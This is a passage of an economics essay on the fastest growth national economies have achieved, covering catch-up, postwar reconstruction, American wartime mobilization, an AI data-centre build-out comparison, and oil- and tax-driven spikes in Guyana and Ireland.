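Parente and Prescott explain why such fast growth is recent. In 1700 the richest country was less than three times as rich as the poorest, so a follower had little to catch up on. The gap then widened for two centuries as the leaders learned to make things that poorer countries did not yet make. Quadrupling income per person within 25 years takes growth of 5.7% a year. No country near the top in income has ever done this, and the leading country has always needed at least 80 years to quadruple its income.

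Their sample, however, includes only countries that had reached 10% of the American level by 1965 and stayed at or above it. It leaves out the poorer countries, which had the most to copy. Latin America as a whole has stayed at roughly a quarter of the leader's income for a century. Parente and Prescott argue that the knowledge is available to everyone, but laws and established interests in many countries restrict which technologies and working practices firms can use, and that a country catches up when it removes enough of those restrictions.

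Guided Civic Revival's *Regular economic development patterns with seismic implications* reports that middle-income countries have grown faster than both poor and rich ones since at least the 1960s. Very poor countries tend to lack capital, skills and stability, while middle-income countries have some industry, cheap labour and still plenty of room to improve. This is a serious problem for the bottom row of the table, because a twentyfold gap often comes with conditions that prevent a country from exploiting it.

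Japan, by contrast, grew faster than the rule predicts. In 1957 its income per person was a quarter of America's, a level at which the table gives growth of 4–5% a year. Over the next twelve years Japan reached half of the American level, even though American income itself grew by 40%, so Japanese income grew by about 9% a year. Lucas's rule describes a tendency among open economies, and the fastest growers can grow much faster than it predicts.

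Parente and Prescott also tried to reproduce Japan's boom in a model, by raising the country's efficiency to the American level in 1957 and letting capital adjust. With a capital share of 0.4, the model economy caught up faster than Japan did. It matched Japan only with a share between about 0.55 and 0.65. They infer that capital must include things that national accounts largely miss, such as skills and knowledge built up inside firms. To use the best methods, a country has to accumulate these too, which takes time and resources.

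### Could the catch-up record still rise?

The median doubling time was two-thirds shorter for Parente and Prescott's late starters than for their early ones, so today's record may not last. The richest countries have advanced since China's boom began, and a poor country that started now would have more to copy.

More countries have learned to grow fast, but the record growth rate has barely risen. South Korea and China started growing fast later than Japan and from lower incomes, with more technology available, yet their fastest long periods of growth were slightly slower than Japan's 9.0% per person a year.

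The way technology spreads may help explain this. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) distinguishes how long a country takes to start using a technology from how widely it then uses it. Delays have shrunk most in poor countries, which should help them catch up faster. But the gap in how widely rich and poor countries use a technology is larger for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. A few factories with the latest machines add little to national output if most firms still work in the old way.

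A well-run poor country with high investment, many farm workers still to move into industry and quick access to foreign technology might therefore beat Japan's rate by a percentage point or two. Growing much faster than that would require faster productivity growth. To sustain 12% growth per person, with capital's share at 0.4 and a constant share of people in work, a country would need productivity to grow 7.2% a year, about three-quarters faster than Japan's productivity grew from 1952 to 1973.

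## How fast did economies grow while rebuilding after war?

West German productivity grew by about 18% a year between 1946 and 1950, according to *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008). That is more than four times Japan's rate during its long boom. West Germany was mainly restarting an economy it already had, which required no new knowledge. Most of its factories were still standing, and its workers knew how to run them.

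Such rebound growth can beat every catch-up record. If output falls from 100 to 50 and returns to 100 over the next five years, it has doubled in five years, which is growth of 2^(1/5) − 1 = 14.9% a year. Peak-relative growth over the whole episode is zero. In general, an economy that loses a share *d* of its output and recovers in *n* years grows by (1 ÷ (1 − *d*))^(1/*n*) − 1 a year:

| Share of output lost | Growth per year if recovery takes 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
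|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 15.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 41.4% | 14.9% | 7.2% |
| 75% | 100% | 32.0% | 14.9% |

Growth measured from the low point depends only on how deep the collapse was and how quickly it ended. After a destructive enough war, it can therefore exceed any threshold if peace comes quickly enough.

### Growth up to the old peak and beyond it

West Germany is the best-documented case. The growth rates below are Eichengreen and Ritschl's, and the output levels follow from them.

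| Period | Output growth per year | Capital growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Output at end of period (1938 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1944 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 124 |
| 1944–1946 | −37.6% | −8.8% | −41.2% | 48 |
| 1946–1950 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 18.1% | 100 |
| 1950–1960 | 8.0% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 215 |

West Germany regained its prewar output in 1950, after four years in which its economy grew an average of 19.9% a year. Output per person grew more slowly, at about 17% a year, because refugees and returning prisoners of war were adding to the population. Over the next ten years, the economy grew an average of 8.0% a year.

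Most of the recovery came late. Output in 1948 was still 64% of its 1938 level, so it must have grown about 25% a year over the next two years. Some of that growth may have existed only in the statistics, because the currency reform of June 1948 gave firms a reason to sell openly the goods they had been hoarding or trading on the black market.

Output was higher in 1944 than in 1938, but the war economy relied on very long hours and forced labour, so 1938 is the fairer peak to compare against. At the average pace of the 1950s, West Germany would have passed the 1944 level in 1953. Output grew by 11.3% a year from its 1946 low to 1960, but by 3.5% a year from its wartime peak to 1960.

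Most war-shattered economies regained their prewar output within five years, the economic historian Tamás Vonyó writes in a column for the research website VoxEU. Austria and Italy, for example, were roughly back at their prewar levels by about 1950. Austria was the only European country that grew nearly as fast as West Germany in the 1950s.

Greece and Japan took longer to recover. Greece went from occupation straight into a civil war that lasted until 1949, and regained its prewar income only in the mid-1950s. Japan's output per person had roughly halved by the end of the war and also passed its old peak in the mid-1950s. Growth during Japan's recovery averaged about 7% a year, slower than the 9.0% it averaged from 1959 to 1970, when output was already well above the old peak. Japan's record is therefore not simply a rebound from a low starting point, unlike West Germany's 19.9%.

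### Why idle factories restart quickly

A factory without coal or a railway produces nothing, however good its machines are. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on targets the rest of the German economy depended on, such as power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways. In 1947, West Germany's coal mines still produced little more than half as much as in 1938. Yet the country's industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936, because wartime investment had outweighed the bombing and the dismantling of factories for reparations. Late in 1948, over two-fifths of industrial machinery was idle.

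In these conditions, repairing one bridge or power line can restore the output of every factory that depends on it. An ordinary economy with capital worth two years of output has to invest about two units to produce one more unit a year. But West Germany doubled its output between 1946 and 1950 with less than 5% more capital. The investment limits on a follower economy hardly apply until the idle capacity runs out.

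Workers' skills also survived the war. Millions of Germans fled or were expelled from Eastern Europe, and together with returning soldiers they more than made up for West Germany's war dead. But bombing had destroyed much of the housing in cities, so many of these people lived in villages without work while city factories were short of labour. Houses take longer to replace than bridges, which is one reason the recovery continued into the 1950s.

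The contribution of institutions is less clear. The economist Mancur Olson argued that war and occupation had removed the cartels and lobbies that were holding back Germany's economy. Eichengreen and Ritschl find little evidence of this. Regulations from the 1930s stayed in force, trade unions resumed industry-wide bargaining, and the big banks, which the Americans had broken up, merged again after 1955. On their account, Germany recovered quickly partly because firms and unions could go back to rules they already knew.

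Eastern Europe had much less to rebuild with. Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union each lost 10–20% of their population between 1939 and 1950, and the murder of the Jews and the expulsion of the Germans left many firms without owners, managers or skilled workers. Vonyó attributes the region's later backwardness partly to this weak reconstruction, as well as to communism.

More recent wars seldom end in a boom either. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) examines 158 conflict endings between 1946 and 2024, comparing the countries involved with others where no conflict was starting or ending at the time. Output recovered only gradually where peace lasted, and failed to recover where fighting resumed. People went back to work, but investment and productivity stayed weak, probably because firms could not borrow and doubted that peace would last.

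The average conflict in their data also did much less damage than the Second World War did to Germany. It reduced output by about 7% within five years, and making up that loss over another five years would add only about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Very fast rebounds happen only when output has collapsed unusually far and the country still has most of what it needs to recover.

### How long did rebuilding drive the postwar boom?

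The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued in the 1960s that rebuilding continues after an economy has regained its old peak. He thought that what a country can produce in the long run depends on the number and skills of its workers, which can keep growing while output collapses. He therefore expected growth to stay fast until output reached its trend line, the level it would have reached without the collapse, and then slow to the trend rate.

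Suppose trend growth in the earlier example was 3% a year and the collapse took two years. By the time output is back at 100, seven years after the peak, the trend line has risen to 123. If output takes five more years to catch up with the trend line, by then at 143, it grows 7.4% a year over that period. Output is above its old peak throughout those five years, but by Jánossy's standard more than half of the growth is still rebuilding.

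Angus Maddison's estimates in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* allow a rough check. The last two columns below compare each country's actual output with what it would have been if growth had continued at its 1870–1913 rate.

| Country | Growth 1870–1913 | Growth 1913–1950 | Growth 1950–1973 | Output in 1950 as share of trend | Output in 1973 as share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
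| Germany (East and West) | 2.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 40% | 75% |
| Austria | 2.4% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 45% | 87% |
| Italy | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 85% | 193% |
| France | 1.6% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 84% | 179% |

Germany and Austria fit the argument well. They had barely grown in 37 years, and then grew fast while still below the old line. Italy and France do not fit it. Both were only about 15% below trend in 1950, grew about as fast as the other two anyway, and had reached nearly double the trend by 1973. Catch-up with the United States is a better explanation for most of their growth. (The comparison uses total output, so changes in population growth affect it too.)

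Jánossy's theory could still hold if the trend itself had become steeper. Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, notes that Jánossy arguably believed in different trends for different periods, each based on investment in people's skills. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any growth can be counted as recovery if the trend is assumed to be steep enough.

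In most statistical tests, rebuilding and catch-up both mattered. Dumke (1990), in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder*, compared 16 rich countries between 1950 and 1980 and found that war damage and the technology gap with the leading country both contributed substantially to growth. Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, followed countries through several periods and concluded that reconstruction explained most of the differences in growth among the core Western economies in the 1950s and 1960s. In the poorer countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rapid catch-up from the late 1950s came mainly from modernization, such as moving workers from farms into industry.

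A later paper by Petros Milionis and Vonyó goes further. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much did World War II boost post-war growth?* (2016), global growth between 1950 and 1975 would have been 40% lower without reconstruction. A growth rate of 5%, for example, would have been 3%. Kelly (2025) disputes this emphasis on reconstruction, arguing in *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age* that such tests undervalue modernization as an explanation.

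The most detailed evidence concerns West Germany, whose economy grew 8.0% a year in the 1950s. If capital's share of income is one third, additional capital accounts for 1.9 percentage points of that growth and additional labour for 0.7. Productivity growth makes up the other 5.4 points, and Eichengreen and Ritschl try to find out where it came from.

They first rule out a simple shortage of capital. Under standard growth theory, such a shortage would have made capital per worker grow three times as fast as output per worker. Instead, capital per worker grew more slowly, at 4.6% a year against 6.9%. Workers leaving farms also explain little of the growth. Even if they had produced nothing on the farms, their move would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year.

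That leaves recovery from the productivity collapse of 1944–1946 as the main candidate. Crafts infers from their discussion that rebuilding may have contributed up to 3.5 points a year. Consistent with this, productivity growth dropped by 3.6 points, to 1.8% a year, between 1960 and 1973. But anything else that helped in the 1950s and then faded would look the same in these figures.

Eichengreen and Ritschl also repeated a study of 15 Western European countries in which the economist Peter Temin had found that farm employment helped explain growth but wartime losses did not. Using the same data and method, they found that both helped explain growth in the 1950s, but West Germany still grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the equation predicted. Measuring wartime losses from 1941 to 1946, instead of from 1938 to 1948, reduced this gap to about 0.6 points. Using actual annual growth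 rates instead of differences in logarithms, which understate fast growth, reduced it to below 0.3.

Both changes are reasonable because the usual years leave out how far output fell after the wartime peak. But fifteen countries is a small sample for separating several causes, and the result depends on how one measures the damage. The case that rebuilding explains the fast growth is strong for West Germany and probably for Austria, but weaker for Western Europe as a whole.

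The dispute matters more for thresholds set at moderately fast growth than for those set at extreme growth. At least one public bet on AI-driven growth measures growth from the previous peak. This excludes West Germany's years of 20% growth but keeps its 8% growth in the 1950s, part of which probably still came from rebuilding.

### Modern wars and the pandemic

Several countries have rebounded much faster in a single year than West Germany did. Bosnia's output grew by nearly 90% in 1996, the first full year after its war, according to World Bank data. Foreign aid paid for much of the repair work. Rwanda's output halved in 1994, the year of the genocide, and then grew by about 35% in 1995.

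Oil can make the swing even larger, because reopening a well restores its output almost at once. Kuwait's economy grew by roughly a third in 1993, as the country restored production at the oil fields that retreating Iraqi troops had set on fire in 1991. Libya's output fell by half or more during the 2011 revolution, then rose by between 85% and 125% in 2012, depending on the estimate. The estimates differ this much because statistics from a country at war are often little more than guesses.

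All four growth rates exceed the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive. But Rwanda's output was still about a third below its 1993 level after its record year, and Bosnia and Libya had not regained their prewar levels either.

The recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic shows that economies can also rebound without a war. The closures of 2020 left buildings and machines intact, so many businesses could reopen as soon as the rules allowed. World output fell by about 3% that year and grew by about 6% in 2021, its fastest growth in decades. Growth over the two years averaged only about 1.4% a year. To rule out even this fairly mild rebound, a threshold for the whole world would have to be above 6% or be measured from the previous peak.

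Shorter periods exaggerate the effect further. American output rose by nearly 8% in the third quarter of 2020. The United States reports quarterly growth as the rate that would result if the same pace lasted a full year, so the official figure was above 30%. Over 2020 as a whole, the American economy shrank by about 2%.

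## How fast did economies grow while mobilizing for war?

Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes rebounds but not war mobilization. The United States regained its 1929 output in 1936 and reached a new peak in 1939, before it began to arm on a large scale. Its economy then grew by an average of more than 17% a year for three years, far faster than any catch-up economy.

| Year | Real GDP, billions of 2017 dollars | Growth of total output | Growth per person |
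|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1,312 | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| 1940 | 1,428 | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| 1941 | 1,681 | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| 1942 | 1,999 | 18.9% | 17.6% |
| 1943 | 2,339 | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| 1944 | 2,525 | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| 1945 | 2,500 | −1.0% | −2.1% |
| 1946 | 2,210 | −11.6% | −12.5% |

The output levels come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) and the growth rates from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* (2025), which republishes the Bureau's data. The per-person rates also use population figures from the U.S. Census Bureau.

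From 1940 to 1943, total output grew by an average of 17.9% a year and output per person by 16.5%. Output fell when the war ended and did not pass its 1944 level again until 1951. Most of the gain lasted, however. Output in 1946 was still 55% higher than in 1940, an average growth rate of 7.5% a year.

### The other war economies grew much more slowly

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison 1998) compares the GDP of the great powers from 1938 to 1945 and the share of national income each spent on the war. The growth rates below are calculated from Harrison's figures. His American series uses older official estimates, which give slower growth than the current ones.

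| Country | Best year, 1940–1944 | Average growth per year, 1939–1944 | Highest military share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.0% (1941) | 11.5% | 42% |
| Britain | 10.1% (1940) | 3.8% | 55% |
| Germany | 6.5% (1941) | 2.6% | 70% |
| Japan | 4.3% (1940) | 0.5% | 76% |
| Soviet Union | 18.7% (1944) | −0.2% | 61% |

The United States devoted the smallest share of its income to the war and grew the fastest. Japan raised its share by 43 percentage points between 1942 and 1944, one of the largest two-year shifts of the war, while its output fell by 4%. Shifting from civilian to military production therefore does not by itself make total output grow quickly.

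Harrison points out that the American economy had far more unused capacity in 1938 than the others. Germany was already spending 23% of its national income on the military in 1939, so it had less left to mobilize. Britain's economy grew by 10% in 1940 and 9% in 1941, as military spending rose from 15% to 53% of national income. It grew by less than 3% in each of the next two years and then shrank.

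The Soviet Union's 18.7% was rebound growth. The German invasion had helped cut Soviet output by about a third between 1940 and 1942, and even after its record year the economy was 13% smaller than in 1940. (The Soviet GDP figures in the printed edition of Harrison's book contain a spreadsheet error, which he corrects on his data page, Harrison, in *Economics of WW2*.)

### Where the American growth came from

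In 1940, after a decade of depression, 14.6% of American civilian workers were unemployed, but by 1944 only 1.2% were. *Wartime Prosperity?*, a critical study of the war economy by the economic historian Robert Higgs (1992), gives these official figures. If people on government emergency work schemes count as employed, the 1940 rate was 9.5%.

Between 1940 and 1944, unemployment fell by about 7.5 million, while the armed forces grew by nearly 11 million. The civilian labour force hardly changed, so roughly 10 million people must have joined the total labour force, which includes the military. Some were young people reaching working age, but many teenagers also left school early, women took jobs outside the home and retired people went back to work. Altogether, the number of people at work or in uniform rose by about 17 million, or roughly 36%.

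They also worked longer. The average week in manufacturing grew 19%, from 38.1 hours to 45.2. Hours rose in most other industries too, though the increase for the whole economy was probably smaller.

Output equals the number of workers times hours per worker times output per hour, so these figures allow a rough breakdown of the 77% rise in output between 1940 and 1944. The breakdown assumes that hours per worker in the whole economy rose at least half as much as in manufacturing, and at most as much.

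| Source of growth | Effect on output, 1940–1944 | Average yearly growth left after removing this source and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| All sources together | +77% | 15.3% |
| Unemployed people finding work or joining the forces | +15% | 11.2% |
| New entrants to the labour force | +18% | 6.8% |
| Longer hours | +9% to +19% | 2.3% to 4.4% |
| Higher output per hour | +10% to +19% | 0% |

The effects multiply, so they do not add up to 77%. Growth accounting would attribute somewhat less of the growth to the extra workers and more to the machines they used.

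Most of the growth came from sources that a country can use only once. Unemployment cannot fall by another 13 percentage points once it has reached 1.2%. A second 19% increase in manufacturing hours would have meant a week of almost 54 hours. The first increase had already helped raise the rate of disabling injuries per hour worked in manufacturing, which rose by more than 30% between 1940 and 1943.

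Growth in output per hour came from using idle plant, building new plant and improving methods, and the data do not separate these sources cleanly. Idle plant is another one-time source. A factory can produce more from the same machines by adding a night shift, but once it runs around the clock it has no more hours to add. New plant can keep adding to growth as long as someone pays for it. The government financed two-thirds of all investment in manufacturing plant and equipment between July 1940 and June 1945. But private investment in the economy as a whole fell by 64% between 1941 and 1943, because the government had first claim on steel, machinery and labour.

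Only better methods can raise output indefinitely, and they can account for at most a few percentage points of the 15.3%. Growth dropped by more than half in 1944, while the war was at its height. This was probably partly because the country ran out of spare workers and partly because the government needed fewer additional weapons. American tank production, for example, fell from 38,500 in 1943 to 20,500 in 1944.

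### How much of the growth was real?

GDP adds up different goods by valuing each at its price. In peacetime these prices roughly reflect what buyers are willing to pay and what the goods cost to make. During the war the government was the only buyer of most weapons, many of which were new types, and it controlled the prices of consumer goods, so real growth is hard to measure.

Weapons became cheaper relative to other goods as factories learned to make them, so measured growth depends on which prices are used. Suppose a country makes 100 civilian goods at $1 each throughout a war and increases its production of weapons from 1 to 50, while the cost of a weapon falls from $2 to $1. The same increase in production raises output from $102 to $200, or 96%, if weapons are valued at $2, but from $101 to $150, or 49%, if they are valued at $1.

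Price controls can also make official statistics understate inflation, and so overstate real growth, because customers may pay more on the black market or get worse goods for the same money. Higgs reports three estimates of how far the official index understated the price level in 1943: 2.3% (Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff), 3.7% (Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz) and 11.1% (Simon Kuznets). Correcting for these errors would lower estimated average growth from 1940 to 1943 by about 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points a year.

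All three estimates are much smaller for 1946 than for 1945, so part of the 1946 fall in output is an illusion too. Friedman and Schwartz's estimate, for example, drops from 8.9% to 3.3%. Their correction would reduce the official fall of 11.6% to between 6% and 7%, if today's figures still contain the same error.

Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, doubted that anyone could add military and civilian output together in the usual way. He published alternative estimates in *National Product in Wartime* (Kuznets 1945) and revised them after the war. The revised series values some weapons at lower prices and leaves out the pay and upkeep of soldiers. He also calculated output using what he called a peacetime concept, which counts military spending only if it adds to the stock of durable equipment and buildings. Higgs went further and excluded all military spending.

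| Estimate of real output | Growth per year, 1940–1943 | Change in 1946 | Growth per year, 1940–1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, current | 17.9% | −11.6% | 7.5% |
| Official, as of 1990 | 18.2% | −19.0% | 6.0% |
| Official, as of 1975 | 14.1% | −12.0% | 5.5% |
| Kuznets, revised | 6.7% | +8.3% | 5.6% |
| Kuznets, peacetime concept | 2.6% | +16.6% | 5.1% |
| Higgs, no military spending | −2.0% | +26.7% | 4.9% |

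(All rows except the top one use gross national product, which was almost the same as GDP in the United States.)

The estimates for 1940–1943 differ by twenty percentage points, but those for 1940–1946 differ by less than three. By 1946 most of the soldiers and weapons plants were producing civilian goods again, so how one values weapons hardly affects the estimates for the longer period. Official statisticians have also revised average growth for 1940–1943 from below 15% to well above it, so whether it passed a threshold near 15% can depend on which revision one uses.

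Kuznets's revised series probably measures the growth of ordinary production better than the official one, and according to Higgs, the Commerce Department later admitted that Kuznets's criticism was valid. But Kuznets acknowledged that his treatment of weapons relied heavily on personal judgment. Leaving out soldiers' pay also excludes the work of more than 11 million people. That makes sense for measuring factory and farm output, but it understates how much work the whole country was doing.

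Higgs's main argument is about the purpose of output, and he compares defence to maintenance, which costs more in a storm without making the house any better. He estimates that real consumption per person fell by more than 6% between 1941 and 1943, while people worked longer hours, lived in more crowded housing and queued for rationed goods. Even in the official figures, consumption grew no faster than the population, or barely faster, between 1941 and 1944. The claim that Americans had a wartime consumer boom is therefore hard to defend.

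The best reply to Higgs is that a country can produce more without its citizens living better. The Commerce Department developed gross national product partly to estimate how much the economy could produce if it switched to making different things, according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP Came to Be, Part Three*. Its first estimate came in January 1942, when the president was proposing a defence budget of $56 billion for 1943, up from $1.6 billion in 1940. Higgs rejects this argument because adding up production requires prices, and wartime prices meant little. But his own list of what American factories produced in five years includes 297,000 aircraft and 86,338 tanks. An estimate that output fell between 1940 and 1943 describes what was left for civilians, while a growth threshold based on GDP would include military production.

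The economic historian Alexander Field questions whether the war made American industry much more efficient. He estimates that total factor productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by about 2.3% a year from 1929 to 1941 but only about 1.3% a year from 1941 to 1948, and that in manufacturing it fell over the later period. He attributes this largely to shortages of materials and the disruption of switching factories to unfamiliar products and then back.

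Supporters of the traditional view point to cases such as the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel. The first took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was about six weeks. The two findings are compatible. Skill at building Liberty ships lost most of its value when the orders stopped, so it would barely affect productivity in 1948.

Kuznets's figures fit Field's conclusion. In the revised series, output grew by 25% between 1940 and 1944. Civilian employment rose by about 14%, and because people also worked longer, total civilian hours rose by 24% to 35%. Output per hour therefore stayed roughly level or fell. The official series gives a more favourable result, but even in that series, better methods explain only a small part of the growth.

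### Why aircraft production grew so much faster than the economy

Single products grew at rates that no whole economy has approached. The table uses Harrison's figures for combat aircraft and GDP.

| Country | Combat aircraft built in 1942 | Combat aircraft built in 1944 | Growth of aircraft output per year | Growth of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24,900 | 74,100 | 73% | 10.2% |
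| Japan | 6,300 | 21,000 | 83% | −2.1% |
| Germany | 11,600 | 34,100 | 71% | 2.4% |
| Soviet Union | 21,700 | 33,200 | 24% | 14.9% |
| Britain | 17,700 | 22,700 | 13% | −1.0% |

Japan more than tripled its aircraft production while its economy shrank. This was possible partly because an industry adds to total growth only in proportion to its size. If aircraft made up 2% of a country's output, 73% growth in aircraft production would add about 1.5 percentage points to GDP growth.

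Fast-growing industries also take workers and materials from the rest of the economy. For example, the American government stopped car companies from making new cars so that their factories could make weapons. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026) lists how many percentage points defence spending added to growth each year. Subtracting these from total growth leaves the contribution of everything else.

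| Year | GDP growth | From defence | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 17.7% | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 29.4 | −10.5 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 20.2 | −3.2 |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 1945 | −1.0% | −5.8 | 4.8 |
| 1946 | −11.6% | −29.8 | 18.2 |

In 1941 the economy still had enough slack for military and civilian production to grow together. In 1942 non-defence output shrank, and more than a third of the growth in defence output only made up for that decline.

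The opposite happened in 1946, when workers and factories returned to civilian production. In an article for the Independent Institute, Higgs calculates from older data that private output grew by 29.5% that year while total GDP fell by 20.6%. The economy could have crossed a growth threshold based only on private output that year, even though total output fell more steeply than in any other year since 1932.

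### Could an AI build-out repeat wartime growth?

Some people compare companies' spending on AI data centres and chips to a war mobilization. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count reported by Tom's Hardware. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Not all of this money is for AI and some of it goes to other countries, but the total also leaves out other companies that are building data centres, so it is a reasonable guide to the scale of the spending.

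The planned $725 billion is 2.6% of American GDP in 2023, and a slightly smaller share of GDP in 2026. By comparison, American military spending rose from 2% of national income in 1940 to 31% in 1942 and 42% in 1943. The 2023 GDP figure is $27.9 trillion, which is GDP per person of $82,697 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross domestic product per capita*, 2024) multiplied by 337 million people (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Population*, 2025).

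Growth depends on how much spending increases, and the gap between AI and wartime spending is even wider on that measure. The planned $315 billion increase in AI spending is about 1.1% of 2023 GDP. Defence investment (military equipment and buildings), the closest wartime equivalent, added 5.8 percentage points to growth in 1941 and 14.3 in 1942 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). To match what all defence spending added in 1941, AI spending would have to rise by about $3.2 trillion in one year, ten times the planned increase.

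If the four companies' spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029. That year's increase would be $1.75 trillion, or 6% of 2023 GDP, which is still about half the share that defence added in 1941. Much of the AI equipment also comes from abroad. Buying an imported chip adds nothing to American GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import.

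The American economy would also need people to do the extra work. If unemployment fell from 4.5% to the wartime low of 1.2%, the number of people at work would rise by about 3.5%, compared with about 15% between 1940 and 1944. Beyond that point, building more data centres would mean building fewer houses, roads and other things, just as making more weapons meant making fewer cars in 1942. Private companies cannot ration consumer goods to free up workers and materials, and they have to expect a profit before they invest.

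So far the build-out has not produced anything like wartime growth. American output rose by 2.1% in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product (GDP) (line 1)* (2026). The bureau's quarterly series shows growth at an annual rate of 1.6% in the first quarter of 2026.

Construction spending alone is therefore very unlikely to produce growth as fast as that of 1941–1943. AI could still raise growth once the data centres are running. Unlike a bomber, which produces nothing people can buy, a data centre running AI that replaces human workers could ease the kind of labour shortage that held back the war economy.

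## Which extreme growth figures come from oil, tax accounting or a single export?

Guyana's economy grew by 63.3% in 2022, more than three times as fast as the American economy in its best year of the Second World War. The growth came from oil. Foreign companies began pumping crude from a ship off Guyana's coast in December 2019 and later brought in more ships. Guyana was not fighting or recovering from a war, and its output was already at a record.

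Measuring growth from the previous peak does not exclude oil-driven growth, because the oil adds to what the country already produced. The same is true when a multinational moves its patents to a small country, or when world demand for a country's main export suddenly jumps.

### New oil in small countries

*Budget Speech 2026*, by Guyana's finance minister (Singh 2026), lists the country's output by industry at constant 2012 prices. The growth rates below are calculated from those figures.

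| Year | Growth of total output | Growth without oil and gas | Oil and gas as share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 43.5% | −7.3% | 37% |
| 2021 | 20.1% | 4.6% | 45% |
| 2022 | 63.3% | 11.5% | 62% |
| 2023 | 33.8% | 12.3% | 68% |
| 2024 | 43.8% | 13.7% | 75% |
| 2025 | 19.3% | 14.3% | 76% |

Guyana's total output rose 6.5-fold between 2019 and 2025, an average of 36.5% a year, which is above the 30% Davidson calls explosive. The non-oil economy grew by 7.9% a year. The International Monetary Fund's staff report *Guyana* (2025) puts average growth for 2022–2024 at 47%, the highest in the world.

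Guyana's output rises in steps because each new oil production ship adds so much. In the first half of 2025 total output grew by only 7.5%, while the non-oil economy grew by 13.8%, according to Guyana's Department of Public Information (2025). A fourth ship started production that August. CBC Barbados' *Guyana registers strong economic growth in the first half of 2026* (2026) reports official figures of 33.3% for total growth and 10.1% for non-oil growth in that half-year. The government expects total growth of 20.8% for the whole of 2026. That implies only about 10% in the second half, which will be compared with months of 2025 when the fourth ship was already running.

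Non-oil growth of 14.3% is fast even by East Asian standards, but it depends partly on oil because it includes the roads and houses that oil money pays for. In 2025 the government got more than half of its revenue from the fund that holds its oil money, and construction grew by 31%. Since 2019 construction has grown by an average of 22.9% a year, services by 6.2% and agriculture by 5.8%. The IMF expects non-oil growth to average 7% a year from 2026 to 2031, according to NCN Guyana (2026).

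The official total probably gives oil too much weight as well. Singh's budget figures imply that Guyana's GDP in 2025 was about G$5.7 trillion at current prices, but it was G$6.7 trillion at 2012 prices. Consumer prices have risen by almost a third since 2012, so the current-price figure would normally be larger. The most likely explanation is that oil cost over $100 a barrel in 2012, against $69 in 2025. The World Bank puts growth in 2025 at 15.4%, nearly four percentage points below the official rate. It estimates that oil output rose by 15.8%, the same as the increase in barrels exported, while the official figure is 21%.

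Equatorial Guinea grew even faster in 1997, after a large offshore oil field opened. Current World Bank data show its output growing by about 150% that year, though older estimates are nearer 70%. The country's growth also differed enormously between two versions of the Penn World Table, so the exact rate is unreliable.

Libya's growth in the 1960s also came from new oil fields, unlike its rebound in 2012. The country began exporting oil in 1961 and was producing more than 3 million barrels a day by 1970. Its economic output grew by more than 20% a year on average over the decade. The government then restricted oil production, which fell by about half in five years.

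GDP counts output where companies produce it, regardless of who receives the income. Guyana exported US$17.8 billion of crude in 2025, and its oil fund received about US$2.5 billion in royalties and profit shares. Much of the rest went to the oil companies' costs and profits.

### Ireland's 26% year

Ireland's economy grew 7.8% in 2015 by the first official estimate, according to the national broadcaster RTÉ (2016). In July 2016 the statistics office revised the figure to 26.3%. Growth that fast was unprecedented among the rich economies of the OECD, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016). Ireland had no new oil field that year, and no building boom large enough to match the figure.

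According to OECD (2016), the main reason was that multinationals had moved intellectual property to Ireland, largely because of its low corporate tax. To see how this raises GDP, suppose an American company's Irish subsidiary sells €10 billion of phones a year. A factory in Asia makes them for €3 billion, and the subsidiary pays its parent €6 billion in royalties for the patents. Irish GDP includes the remaining €1 billion. If the parent transfers the patents to the subsidiary, the royalties stop and Irish GDP rises by €6 billion, although nobody in Ireland does anything new.

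A 2016 parliamentary answer in the Oireachtas, Ireland's legislature, also lists aircraft leasing. Companies imported planes and rented them out abroad, which earned large fees but created few jobs. A journal article by Khder and co-authors found no increase in employment or new physical capital comparable to the jump in GDP.

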